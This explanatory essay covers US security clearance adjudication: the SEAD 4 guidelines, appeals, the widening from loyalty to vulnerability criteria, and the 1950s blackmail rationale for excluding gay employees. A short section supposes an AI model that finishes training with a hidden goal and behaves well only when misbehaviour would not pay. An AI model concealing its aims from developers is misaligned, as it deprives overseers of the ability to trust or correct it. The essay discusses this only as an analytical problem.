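# Whole-person adjudication in United States security clearances, and whether its vulnerability criteria could be used to judge an AI

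## What does a security clearance decision decide?

A security clearance is an official finding by a United States agency that a person may see classified information or hold a sensitive position. Federal rules also call it national security eligibility. Classified information has three levels, based on how much damage its disclosure could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage), and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). Some Top Secret information has further access controls and is called Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI).

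In a security clearance decision, called adjudication, a trained official reads the results of a background investigation and then grants, denies or revokes the clearance. Unlike a court, which mostly judges what somebody did, the adjudicator has to judge what somebody will do with secrets over the years to come. Civil servants, military personnel and employees of private contractors all face the same criteria. These are set out in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as SEAD 4 (Security Executive Agent Directive 4), which every executive agency has had to apply since 8 June 2017. The guidelines come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance process across the government.

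### From sponsorship to the adjudicator's desk

An engineer whom a defence contractor wants to hire for work on a classified system cannot apply for a clearance on her own. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, usually after making a conditional job offer. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in 2026, describes this as the first of up to six steps.

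She then fills in a long questionnaire about her life and may have to give fingerprints. The agency runs quick checks on her credit, identity, citizenship and any police record, and it may let her start work with an interim clearance. In January 2025 President Trump authorised interim clearances at the Top Secret/SCI level for up to six months so that new officials could begin before their investigations ended, according to a former CIA executive in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

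The background investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An investigator checks the engineer's answers against records and, where the position requires it, interviews her and people who know her. According to the essay in Homeland Security Newswire, the investigation may cover jobs, finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use. The sources may include employers, neighbours, friends and family.

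The investigator passes the file to an adjudicator, who makes the decision. Some agencies add a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. Despite these checks, the process still relies heavily on applicants being candid. SEAD 4 describes it as "predicated upon individuals providing relevant information" about themselves, and treats deliberate falsification as a serious concern regardless of what the lie was meant to hide.

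### The standard and the 13 guidelines

The adjudicator may approve an applicant only if eligibility is "clearly consistent with the national security interests of the United States", and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Unlike in a criminal trial, doubt counts against the person being judged, so the engineer can be denied a clearance over an unresolved question in her file, even if nobody has shown that she did anything wrong.

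The adjudicator weighs all reliable information about the person together, favourable and unfavourable, past and present. SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept and organises the information under thirteen guidelines. Each guideline states a concern, then lists disqualifying conditions (facts that raise the concern and may justify denial) and mitigating conditions (circumstances that reduce or remove the concern). The table below draws on the plain-language examples in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues.

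| Guideline | Example of a fact that raises concern |
| --- | --- |
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, sabotage or terrorism against the country |
| B. Foreign Influence | Close contact with foreign citizens that could create pressure |
| C. Foreign Preference | Service in a foreign government or military |
| D. Sexual Behavior | Conduct that somebody could use for blackmail |
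| E. Personal Conduct | Lies or omissions on security forms |
| F. Financial Considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known source |
| G. Alcohol Consumption | Driving under the influence |
| H. Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse | Use of illegal drugs |
| I. Psychological Conditions | Failure to follow prescribed treatment |
| J. Criminal Conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a conviction |
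| K. Handling Protected Information | Storage of protected information on an unauthorised system |
| L. Outside Activities | Work for a foreign organisation |
| M. Use of Information Technology | Unauthorised access to a computer system |

Only Guideline A is directly about loyalty, though B and C are closely related to it. Most of the guidelines concern habits, weaknesses and past conduct, which an investigator can check in records or by asking neighbours.

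### Statement of reasons, hearing and appeal

Suppose the file shows that the engineer owes several years of back taxes, and the adjudicator cannot make the required finding. The next step depends on her employer. If she works for a contractor, her case goes to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992). That directive now includes the 2017 guidelines as an attachment.

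If that office does not clear her, it issues a statement of reasons, which must be as detailed as national security permits. She has 20 days to answer under oath, and she must admit or deny each allegation, since a general denial does not count. If neither side asks for a hearing, an administrative judge decides on the written record, after giving her 30 days to respond to the government's file. At a hearing she may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the people who gave evidence against her. The right to cross-examine has exceptions. For instance, the judge may consider a statement from a confidential intelligence informant she cannot question, but then only the Secretary of Defense or the head of the department concerned can make a final decision against her.

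The government's lawyer must prove any fact that the applicant disputes. Once the facts are established, the directive gives the applicant "the ultimate burden of persuasion", which matters most when nobody disputes the facts. For example, an applicant who admits all of a tax debt must still convince the judge that granting her a clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest.

If she loses, she has 15 days to file a notice of appeal. The Appeal Board considers whether the record could reasonably support the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the required procedure, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law. It takes no new evidence. The board can affirm the decision, reverse it or send it back. After a final denial, she cannot reapply until a year after the first unfavourable decision. The directive excludes SCI and special access programmes from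 all of these rules.

### What a favourable decision gives her

A person needs more than a favourable decision to see classified information. Walsh and colleagues name three conditions for access: the agency finds the person eligible, it grants the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the specific information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance is not entitled to read Top Secret papers from a programme she does not work on. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* accordingly counts people who are "in access" separately from those who are only eligible. In contractor cases, a favourable decision makes the person eligible only up to the level that their job requires, while an unfavourable one makes them ineligible at every level.

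The decision also stays open to review. Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated every five to ten years. The government has now moved them to continuous vetting, in which automated systems check records on things like credit, arrests, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity throughout a person's service. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractor staff, though they must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Czyz (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the number of automated alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2025.

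### How many people, and how long they wait

In October 2015, 4,249,053 people were eligible for a security clearance, according to the ODNI report cited in *Eligibility for Federal Gov't Security Clearances Fell 6% in FY 2015* (Edwards, 2016). That count is old, but the recent caseload is consistent with a system of that size. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA conducted about 426,400 Secret and 142,800 Top Secret investigations, according to *DCSA's Identity Crisis, Congressional Scrutiny, and GAO's Stark Warnings* (ClearanceJobs, 2026). The backlog of investigations of all kinds peaked at 725,000 in April 2018 and had fallen to roughly 100,000 by January 2026.

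Waiting times are harder to pin down, because agencies publish figures for different stages and different groups of applicants:

- For the whole process, across the government, Czyz reported an average of 206 days for an initial Top Secret clearance in the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, against a goal of 114.
- For the investigation alone, PAC's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gave DCSA's averages a year later as 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, the fastest in more than a decade. (PAC is the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.)
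- For contractor applicants, from start to finish, ClearanceJobs more recently reported 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret.

For contractors, adjudication took 126 of the 243 days and 117 of the 197, longer than the investigation in both cases. A faster investigation would therefore shorten only the smaller part of our engineer's wait.

The first two of these averages also leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which presumably include many of the difficult ones. Congress established that "fastest 90%" approach in 2004, and PAC's *Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) announced a change to it. The older numbers are even less reliable. When GAO checked 305 of the statistics that ODNI used for oversight in one quarter of fiscal year 2024, 191 (63 percent) were inaccurate or incomplete. A faulty calculation method affected the timing figures for 95 percent of completed clearances, and much of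 the data given to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Officials told GAO that they corrected the method from fiscal year 2025. Some of the apparent slowdown between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come from the corrected method, though GAO also found that waits were lengthening before the correction.

### A prediction without a test for loyalty

The best-known account of what the clearance process is supposed to produce comes from the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy moved to deny him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for being a felon in possession of a gun, two earlier firearms convictions that he had left off his job application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Egan replied that he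 had already been punished for his crimes, that he thought the form asked only about convictions from the past seven years, and that alcohol had not been a problem for him for three years. The Navy still denied the clearance, and he lost his job because he did not have one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the substance of the clearance denial.

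A decision about a person's clearance is "only an attempt to predict his possible future behavior", Justice Blackmun wrote for the Court, and not a judgement of his character. In particular, the official has to predict whether he might compromise secrets under compulsion or for some other reason. The prediction may rest on past conduct or on concerns unrelated to conduct, and the Court's example of the latter was close relatives living in a country hostile to the United States. An applicant with a spotless record can therefore be refused clearance because of where her parents live, and the refusal does not imply that she is disloyal. The Court quoted an earlier judge's description of clearance decisions as "an inexact science at best", because the official has to forecast the actions of both the applicant and outsiders whom nobody has yet identified.

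Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Egan* applies. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, written for the Law Library of Congress, objected that executive officials cite the case for sweeping presidential powers when it began as a question about what Congress intended in a statute. That dispute is about who has final authority and does not affect the Court's description of a clearance as a forecast.

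SEAD 4 requires something that sounds much stronger than a forecast. Its introduction says that holders "must be unquestionably loyal to the United States". Yet Guideline A states: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." The indicators include taking part in acts against the United States and placing another country's interests above its own. An adjudicator can find evidence of disloyalty, but has no procedure that would establish loyalty. In practice, "unquestionably loyal" has to mean that the file contains no good reason to doubt the person's loyalty. Elsewhere the directive describes the finding more modestly, as a determination that the person is "an acceptable security risk", which seems closer to what an adjudicator can determine. Guideline A alone could not distinguish a loyal engineer from one who plans to sell secrets but has left no trace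 of the plan. The other guidelines could do so only if an investigator can find debts, lies or foreign ties in the second engineer's background.

### The same problem with an AI

Developers of artificial intelligence have a similar problem. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules that somebody wrote out. During training, software feeds the model large amounts of text, or gives it tasks and scores the results, and adjusts the numbers to make better output more likely. An agent is a model that can use tools to run code, search files or send messages, and can carry a task through many steps with little supervision. Developers would like to give agents important work, such as writing the software that their own security depends on. Like the engineer's job, that work comes with access to things that an untrustworthy holder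 could leak or damage.

Training selects for how a model behaves, and developers cannot reliably infer its aims from its parameters afterwards. A model might finish training with a hidden goal, meaning an aim that it pursues, or would pursue given the chance, and does not reveal to its developers. Good behaviour in tests is consistent with having no such goal, but also with behaving well only while misbehaviour would bring no benefit. An adjudicator faces roughly the same problem with an applicant whose file is clean. Clearance agencies respond by asking what could compromise a person, such as debts, relatives abroad or a secret worth hiding. A developer could try asking the same about an AI, and could also test how it behaves under pressure thousands of times, which no agency can do with a single applicant. It is much less clear whether good answers would justify trusting a model whose aims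 remain unknown.

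## Why did the test widen from loyalty to vulnerability?

Under the loyalty programme that President Truman created in March 1947, agencies judged whether employees were disloyal, rather than what could compromise them. The programme covered every civilian job in the executive branch, whether or not the job involved secrets. *Executive Order 9835*, published by the Truman Library, directed investigators to the files of the FBI, military intelligence and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and to police forces, schools and former employers. To reject somebody on loyalty grounds, an agency needed good reason to believe that the person was "disloyal to the Government of the United States".

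The order listed the evidence that could support such a belief: sabotage or espionage, treason or sedition, advocacy of violent revolution, deliberate leaks, service to another government's interests, and membership in or sympathy with groups that the Attorney General had designated as subversive. Every item concerned what a person had done or whose side she was on. Gambling debts and a drinking problem would not have counted against a loyal clerk under this test.

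Truman (1951) later made removal easier, though the test still concerned loyalty. Under his amendment, an agency needed only "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty" of the person and no longer had to believe that the employee was disloyal.

President Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) revoked the 1947 order and widened the test beyond loyalty. It required agencies to ensure that each person's employment was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", a phrase that survives almost unchanged in SEAD 4. The order kept the old grounds of disloyalty but put a new group ahead of them, to be applied according to how much the job mattered to national security. Most of the new grounds were reliability criteria, which count a fact against someone because it suggests poor judgement, weak self-control or disregard for rules. They included lies on official forms, crime, habitual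 drunkenness, drug addiction, serious mental illness without evidence of cure, and "sexual perversion". The last was a vulnerability criterion, which counts a fact against someone because others could use it to coerce, induce or manipulate them. It covered any facts suggesting that an employee "may be subjected to coercion, influence, or pressure" to act against the country's interests.

A good argument for adding vulnerability to the test is that a loyal person may still hand over documents if the threat against her is bad enough, yet she would have passed the 1947 loyalty test.

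Politics also helped to widen the test. *These People Are Frightened to Death* (Adkins, 2016), a history drawn from the National Archives' records of Congress, describes how Senator Joseph McCarthy spoke in February 1950 of "unsafe risks" at the State Department. Two of his cases concerned homosexuality. A department official then told senators that the department had ousted 91 gay employees as security risks. When a Senate committee under Millard Tydings investigated McCarthy's charges but considered only loyalty, critics called its inquiry a whitewash. "Security risk" was a broader category than "disloyal", and Adkins notes that investigators were finding gay employees but not Communists, which encouraged them to keep looking. The wider test seems to have appealed partly because evidence that someone was a security risk was easier to find than evidence of disloyalty.

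### Hearings, then common guidelines

Executive Order 10865 (1960) dealt with how an accused person could answer Eisenhower's question, without changing the question itself. It followed *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a Supreme Court case in which an engineer challenged the loss of his clearance, which was based on statements from informants he never got to question. The order gave contractor employees the right to an evidentiary hearing. GAO later noted that no statute or executive order specified equivalent rights for the government's own employees, and that procedures for them varied by agency.

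The next big change came in August 1995, when President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968. According to ODNI's *Executive Orders* page, it "establishes a uniform Federal personnel security program" for employees who need access to classified information. The 1947 and 1953 orders had instead dealt with who should work for the government at all. The 1995 order also barred discrimination based on sexual orientation in granting access.

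Common adjudicative guidelines followed in 1997, and President George W. Bush approved a revision in 2005. The White House's *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information* (2005) still required "unquestioned allegiance", but opened with facts that might force a person to choose between her commitment to the United States and "any other compelling loyalty". She might face that choice later even if she is entirely loyal when the adjudicator assesses her.

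SEAD 4 replaced those guidelines in 2017. The Department of Energy adopted it in *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017), which states that the new standards "do not differ substantively" from the old ones and are expected to produce the same decisions. Eisenhower's order formally remained in force until President Obama revoked it in January 2017, nearly 64 years after it was signed.

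Most changes after 1953 therefore concerned procedure or sorted existing concerns into guidelines. The big exception was the treatment of gay employees. Agencies excluded them for decades, largely on the ground that they could be blackmailed, so their exclusion is the fullest historical test of a vulnerability criterion.

### The blackmail argument of 1950

The official case for keeping gay people out of government came from the Senate Subcommittee on Investigations, which held closed hearings in the summer of 1950 under Senator Clyde Hoey of North Carolina. Its report, *Employment of Homosexuals and Other Sex Perverts in Government* (1950), called them "generally unsuitable" on the grounds that they broke the law, lacked emotional stability and corrupted their colleagues. It also called them security risks, arguing mainly that they could be blackmailed.

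The argument was roughly that most gay people hid their sexuality because society treated them as outcasts. Criminal gangs already made a living by threatening to expose them, and a foreign agent could make the same threat and ask for documents instead of money. On this reasoning, nobody in that position should hold a government job.

The subcommittee's evidence for the first two steps was reasonably good. Police described gangs who impersonated officers and extorted large sums from respected people over long periods, and said that most victims were too frightened to report it. Its evidence for the step that mattered, from money to secrets, was much thinner:

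- It named one case, that of Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence chief. On the subcommittee's account, Russian agents caught him with a man in a trap they had set, and he gave them Austria's war plans to avoid exposure.
- It mentioned other cases in which Nazi and Communist agents had tried to get information from American officials by the same threat. It gave no names, dates or numbers, and its wording was that the agents "attempted" this.
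- It relied on the unanimous opinion of the FBI, the CIA and the military intelligence services. The FBI testimony it quoted was about Russian orders to look for officials' weaknesses of every kind, and did not single out homosexuality.

Redl was a real spy, but the subcommittee got basic facts about him wrong. It called him "Captain Raedl", though he was a colonel. It said his government discovered him after the First World War began, but he had killed himself more than a year earlier, in May 1913. It also implied that the Russians recruited him after he became counterintelligence chief in 1912, whereas TIME's *Object Lesson*, a retelling that drew the same moral, reported that he spied for eleven years. These errors don't rule out blackmail, but they suggest that nobody checked the story carefully before using it to justify a personnel policy.

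The report also counted 4,954 cases of employees accused of being gay since January 1947, of which 4,380 were in the armed forces. Its statistics do not include the number of employees whom a foreign power had successfully blackmailed, and Adkins concludes that evidence of the supposed vulnerability "was lacking".

Some witnesses and officials had told the subcommittee as much. The acting director of the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service wrote that a gay employee was not necessarily a bad security risk and that agencies should decide each case on its merits, which is close to today's whole-person concept. The subcommittee's chief counsel, who drafted its report, dismissed such views as unrealistic, according to Adkins. The subcommittee heard from no gay men or lesbians.

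The policy also went further than the argument supported. The risk that someone could be blackmailed for secrets is a reason to keep him away from secrets, but a poor reason to refuse to employ him as a janitor. After hearing the CIA's director, one senator concluded that even a gay janitor was dangerous, because he might bring in a friend who would rise to run a division. Eisenhower's order then made that conclusion policy by barring gay people from federal employment in general. Historians estimate that between 5,000 and tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

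### What later research and audits found

In 1975 the Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal civilian employment, stopped agencies from refusing people jobs because they were gay. Security clearance policy took longer to change. According to the American Foreign Service Association's article *Gays in the Foreign Service* (1992), the National Security Agency did not decide until 1988 to give gay employees access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, and then only under certain circumstances.

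By that time the Defense Department had asked its own personnel security research centre to look at the evidence. The Pentagon did not publish the resulting study, *Nonconforming sexual orientations and military suitability* (Sarbin and Karols, 1988). Congressman Gerry Studds obtained it in October 1989 after more than six months of trying (Studds, 1990, *Debunking the Pentagon's Prejudice*). Dyer's *Gays in uniform* (1990) printed the study, and the publisher's summary of the book says that this study and a companion study found no justification for keeping gay people out of the military. The study's brief was to survey what was known about security risk. Sarbin admitted to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that it had gone further, and said the researchers had followed the data.

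Sarbin then addressed clearances directly in *Homosexuality and Personnel Security* (1991), where he separated two questions that the Hoey subcommittee had conflated: whether gay people are less trustworthy as a class, and whether a gay person with a secret is open to blackmail. He found few data to support the belief that being gay makes anyone unreliable or disloyal. Trustworthiness varied as widely among gay people as among everyone else, so knowing that someone was gay did not help an adjudicator judge whether to trust them. He concluded that gay people posed no greater blackmail risk than heterosexuals, provided that their sexuality could be "safely disclosed".

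Sarbin also objected that officials, lacking systematic data, had generalised from anecdotes, which can suggest a hypothesis but cannot confirm it. The Redl story is a good example. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that coercion never happened, because successful blackmail may leave no trace, and the ban itself prevented anyone from observing how openly gay officials would have handled secrets. Still, the Hoey subcommittee had the intelligence services as witnesses and a strong motive to publicise an American case, and the one traitor it could name had served another country a generation earlier.

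GAO's *Security Clearances* (1995) examined practice at eight agencies, not including the CIA or the National Security Agency. They had denied, revoked or suspended 2,526 clearances in fiscal year 1993, and auditors read 129 of those cases in detail. Sexual orientation was not the reason in any of the 129. GAO also advertised through more than 30 gay and lesbian publications for people who thought their sexuality had affected their clearance, and identified 25 cases. Nobody had lost a clearance in the nine that arose after 1990.

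Of the 16 cases before 1991, eight had ended in revocation, and GAO concluded that those people had apparently lost their clearances for concealing their sexuality rather than for the sexuality itself. Five of the eight worked for defence contractors. Some had not told investigators about their sexuality, some had not told relatives and colleagues, and others had been involved with foreign nationals. Three of the five got their clearances back.

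GAO was auditing decisions, not counting blackmail attempts, so its findings are only indirect evidence about coercion. But they show that the agencies had come to see concealment as the problem. All eight said that being gay was no longer a criterion, though they still treated the concealment of exploitable behaviour as a concern.

### How the ban strengthened the blackmailer

A threat of exposure works only if exposure would hurt the target more than giving in. A gay official exposed in the 1950s might lose his family and friends, might face prosecution, and would very probably lose his job. The government was responsible for the job loss, and it was making that loss more likely and more severe while citing the danger of blackmail as its reason.

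Figures from the Senate Subcommittee on Investigations show how fast this happened. Civilian agencies outside the armed services handled 192 cases between January 1947 and the end of March 1950, about five a month. In the next seven months, with Congress watching, they handled 382, about 55 a month. A disclosure had become more likely to end a career, though nothing about the employees themselves had changed.

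As Adkins recounts, the Civil Service Commission also began to insist that agencies record "the true reasons" for resignations, so that a person could no longer leave quietly and find another federal post. The FBI asked police forces across the country to note federal employment on arrest fingerprint cards, so an arrest in California could get a man fired in Washington. Something similar happened to the astronomer Franklin Kameny, whom the Army Map Service fired in 1957 over an arrest in California the year before. George Raines, a psychiatrist who testified to the subcommittee in July 1950, described the effect on gay officials: "These people are frightened to death."

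The ban also gave gay officials a reason not to report blackmail, which was probably the worse damage from a security officer's point of view. Reporting is the best defence against blackmail, because an agency that learns of an approach early can protect its secrets and perhaps catch the agent behind it. Under Eisenhower's order, agencies were supposed to tell the FBI about any sign that somebody had come under pressure. But a gay official who reported an approach would have had to reveal the reason for it, which was grounds for dismissal, so reporting could harm him about as much as the exposure the blackmailer threatened.

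The policy also created evidence that seemed to confirm it. Once disclosure meant dismissal, the only gay employees left in government were those who had kept their sexuality secret. An investigator looking at them would have found that nearly all were hiding something and were anxious about it. The subcommittee reported this anxiety and treated it as a fact about gay people.

The ban did not create all of the vulnerability. Blackmail gangs also preyed on people with no connection to the government. Gay sex was a crime throughout the country, and when Sarbin wrote in 1991 it was still a crime in about half the states. The subcommittee's own account of employees' stated fears mentions friends, associates and the public, but not employers. If the government had dropped the ban in 1953, it would still have employed many people with a dangerous secret. But losing a career and the prospect of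 another is a large harm, and the threat of it was the only part of the vulnerability that the government could have removed by changing its own personnel rules.

### Leverage, whatever its source

Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that an adjudicator deciding a case in 1955 could not repeal the criminal law, change public opinion or lift the ban. If exposure would ruin the applicant, a foreign agent has leverage over him, and that leverage is equally strong whether it comes from society, the law or the government itself. The applicant is vulnerable even though that may be unjust. This reasoning remained in use long after the exclusion ended. Heuer (1996), a guide to when sexual behaviour becomes a security risk, quotes an intelligence directive that treated such behaviour as a concern if it exposed a person to pressure "because of susceptibility to blackmail or coercion". The guide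 applies that test to a wide range of sexual behaviour. An affair that a married official is desperate to hide presumably raises the same worry.

This reply succeeds as a defence of the individual adjudicator, but it does much less to defend the people who wrote the rule, since they could change one of the main causes of the risk and chose to increase it. They could also have asked how to make the employee's secret useless as leverage, which would have protected the information and kept the employee.

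Disclosing a secret protects against blackmail, because a threat to tell an employer who already knows and does not mind is empty, and if the family knows too, a blackmailer has little left to reveal. By 1987 Defense Department regulations reflected this reasoning, treating concealment from family, close associates, supervisors or coworkers as a possible ground for refusing a clearance. This was an advance in that applicants could now do something about the concern, but it was also harsh. They had to come out to relatives and colleagues however badly those people might take it, and so bore the whole burden of removing a risk that other people's hostility had created. By the time of the GAO audit, the department was planning to drop the requirement.

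Disclosure could not have worked under Eisenhower's order, because it got people fired. An institution has to remove its own penalty for disclosure before it makes sense to ask people to come forward. This is Sarbin's condition about safe disclosure, and the later rules broadly follow it. The 2005 guidelines barred adjudicators from drawing an adverse inference "solely on the basis of the sexual orientation of the individual". SEAD 4, as reprinted by the Department of Energy, bans such discrimination in its introduction, so the ban covers all 13 guidelines. Adjudicators must still consider the potential for pressure and coercion, but they also consider whether a clearance holder reported a problem voluntarily. The rule in SEAD 4 that mental health counselling alone cannot count against anyone seems to apply the same lesson, since people who expect a penalty for seeking treatment will tend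 to avoid it or hide it.

Disclosure does not remove every vulnerability, because some do not depend on secrecy. Suppose an engineer's parents live in a country whose security service is willing to threaten them. Telling a sympathetic employer about them does not weaken the threat. Disclosure helps only partly with debt. It stops anyone from using the debt to blackmail her, but she still needs the money and might accept it from the wrong person.

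## What are debt, foreign ties, substance use and misconduct taken to show?

An adjudicator may refuse one engineer a clearance because her parents live in a hostile country, and refuse her colleague because he has ignored his tax bills for years. SEAD 4 treats both facts as security concerns, but for different reasons. Others could use her parents to put pressure on her (vulnerability), while his unpaid taxes suggest disregard for rules (reliability). Eisenhower added both concerns to the loyalty test in 1953. Some of SEAD 4's conditions instead cover conduct that the system exists to exclude, so adjudicators don't need to predict anything from it (verdict). A single guideline often combines more than one of these three kinds of reasoning.

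The risk of blackmail by a foreign agent is only part of what the system considers, though people often use it to explain the whole. Of the 13 guidelines, only B (foreign influence), D (sexual behaviour) and E (personal conduct) list exposure to coercion or exploitation as a reason for concern. Guideline F, on finances, is mainly about self-control and the need to raise money. The stated concerns of G and H, on alcohol and drugs, do not mention coercion. Under Guideline J, on crime, coercion counts in an applicant's favour if somebody pressured her into the offence and that pressure is gone.

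The statements of concern tend to combine several worries, so the mitigating conditions are often a better guide to the reasoning. Under Guideline F, for example, the cause of a debt matters a great deal, which it would not if debt were a concern only because someone could exploit it.

### Foreign ties

Guideline B contains the clearest vulnerability reasoning in the directive. A foreign contact or interest is a concern if someone could use it to manipulate, induce, pressure or coerce a person into helping a foreign government, group or individual. Contact with a foreign relative counts only if it creates "a heightened risk" of exploitation, and the adjudicator considers which country the relative lives in and whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Sharing a home with someone of any citizenship, or having a large investment in a foreign business, can also count if it creates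 that heightened risk.

The guideline also covers conflicts of interest without any threat. Suppose the engineer's brother runs a company abroad that needs the design she is working on, and she wants him to succeed. SEAD 4 lists a "desire to help a foreign person, group, or country" as a possible source of conflict with her duty to protect information. Her brother doesn't have to pressure her, or even know about the design. The worry is partly about whose interests she would put first, which is close to the question of allegiance.

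Most of Guideline B's mitigating conditions describe foreign ties that are too weak to pressure or influence an applicant. Her relatives' country or jobs may make a conflict unlikely. The contact may be casual and rare, or the property abroad may be worth too little to influence her. It also helps if she has promptly reported contacts, requests or threats from foreigners as her agency requires. None of these conditions involves reform, because she has not done anything wrong.

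Guideline B also lacks a condition, found in some form in each of Guidelines D to H, for behaviour that happened so long ago or so rarely that it is unlikely to recur. This makes sense for a vulnerability criterion, because a drink-driving arrest becomes less informative after ten years without another incident, but the engineer's parents still live in the same country.

One mitigating condition in Guideline B differs from the rest because it relies on the applicant resisting foreign pressure, which may be as strong as ever. It applies if her relationships and loyalties in the United States are so "deep and longstanding" that the adjudicator can expect her to resolve any conflict in the country's favour. With no positive test for allegiance, the adjudicator has to infer her loyalty from outward signs, presumably ties such as a spouse, children, a house and a long career in the country. In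 the hardest foreign-influence cases, the adjudicator may therefore end up judging loyalty, even though vulnerability reasoning looks like a way to avoid doing so.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns a person's own choices rather than what others could do to her. The 2005 guidelines counted possession of a current foreign passport as a potential disqualifier. Under a 2017 change, clearance holders across the government could keep foreign passports and, with some limits, use them, according to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017). The remaining concerns are failing to report the passport when required and failing to use an American one when entering or leaving the United States. As with the treatment of gay employees, the objection shifted from having the passport towards concealing it.

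### Sexual behaviour and personal conduct

Guideline D, on sexual behaviour, combines all three kinds of reasoning. Such behaviour is a concern if it is criminal, reflects a lack of judgement or discretion, or could expose the person to coercion, exploitation or duress. The disqualifying conditions include compulsive behaviour that the person cannot stop, which bears on reliability, and behaviour that makes them vulnerable to pressure.

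Two of the mitigating conditions are in tension. One applies when the behaviour "no longer serves as a basis for coercion", for example because a married official has told his wife about an affair. The other applies when the behaviour is "strictly private, consensual, and discreet". Discretion is reassuring if the worry is about the official's judgement, but a blackmailer could use an affair that he has kept secret. SEAD 4 does not rank the two conditions, so the adjudicator has to decide which worry the case raises.

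Guideline E, on personal conduct, is mostly about reliability and above all about candour. Failing to cooperate with the process without reasonable cause, or refusing to give full and truthful answers, will normally end an application. An agency can hardly investigate somebody who will not answer its questions, but SEAD 4 also gives a predictive reason, suggesting that deliberate falsification may predict whether a person is willing or able to protect national security. The lie is itself a small breach of trust towards the agency that would have to rely on the applicant. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a handbook for adjudicators, gives falsification its own chapter, separate from the one on personal conduct.

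The main mitigating condition for a lie is a prompt, good-faith correction made before anyone confronts the applicant with the facts. If she left an arrest off her form, correcting it before then is some evidence of honesty, while correcting it afterwards mainly shows that she knows the investigator has found out.

Guideline E also contains the broadest vulnerability criterion in the directive. It covers any conduct, or concealment of conduct, that could expose a person to exploitation or duress, including anything that would damage her personal, professional or community standing if it became known. It also covers conduct abroad that is illegal either there or in the United States. The matching mitigating condition is that she has taken "positive steps to reduce or eliminate vulnerability", whether or not she regrets the conduct.

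A secret drinking habit can therefore raise a question about blackmail, even though Guideline G doesn't mention blackmail. Adjudicators also weigh the potential for pressure as one of the nine factors they apply to conduct of every kind. So coercion can be relevant to alcohol, drugs and debt, although the guidelines on those subjects give other reasons for concern.

### Two routes from debt to betrayal

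Guideline F first treats debt as a sign of character, since failure to pay debts or live within one's means may indicate "poor self-control, lack of judgment, or unwillingness to abide by rules". It also treats a financially overextended person as being at greater risk of having to do something illegal or questionable to raise money. This account involves no blackmailer, and it would fit a spy who approaches an intelligence service and offers to sell documents.

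The consultancy EASI Consult made the same division more explicitly in its review for ODNI (2010) of the social science behind Guideline F. The review described at least two ways financial trouble could precede a security violation. One is motive, since a person who needs money can get it by selling secrets. Another is personality, since some traits that get people into financial trouble may also make them more likely to break security rules. The review listed low emotional stability, low conscientiousness, weak self-control, competitiveness, and a tendency to believe that outside forces control one's life.

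The two routes lead to different conclusions about the same debt. Two engineers might each owe $60,000, one after cancer treatment and the other after two years of online betting. They need money about equally, so on the motive route they are roughly equal risks. On the personality route, only the gambler's debt is meaningful evidence of poor self-control. Paying off both debts would remove the motive in both cases, but the gambler would still have the traits that led to his debt.

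SEAD 4 mostly supports the personality route here. Under it, debt is less of a concern if the causes were "largely beyond the person's control", such as job loss, a medical emergency, divorce or identity theft, and the person acted responsibly in the circumstances, even if they still owe the full amount. Applicants who are still in debt can also qualify for mitigation by starting a good-faith repayment plan and sticking to it, or by making an arrangement with the tax authority and complying with it. The disqualifying condition for unwillingness to pay is even clearer support, because it applies "regardless of the ability to do so" and so covers a millionaire who refuses to pay his builder but has no financial need to sell secrets.

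The patient with the medical debt therefore gets more leniency than concern about motive alone would justify. This seems defensible, both because it is fair and because very many people are in debt and very few of them sell secrets, so need alone is weak evidence. But it makes Guideline F a poor example of pure vulnerability reasoning, even though debt is usually the first example people give.

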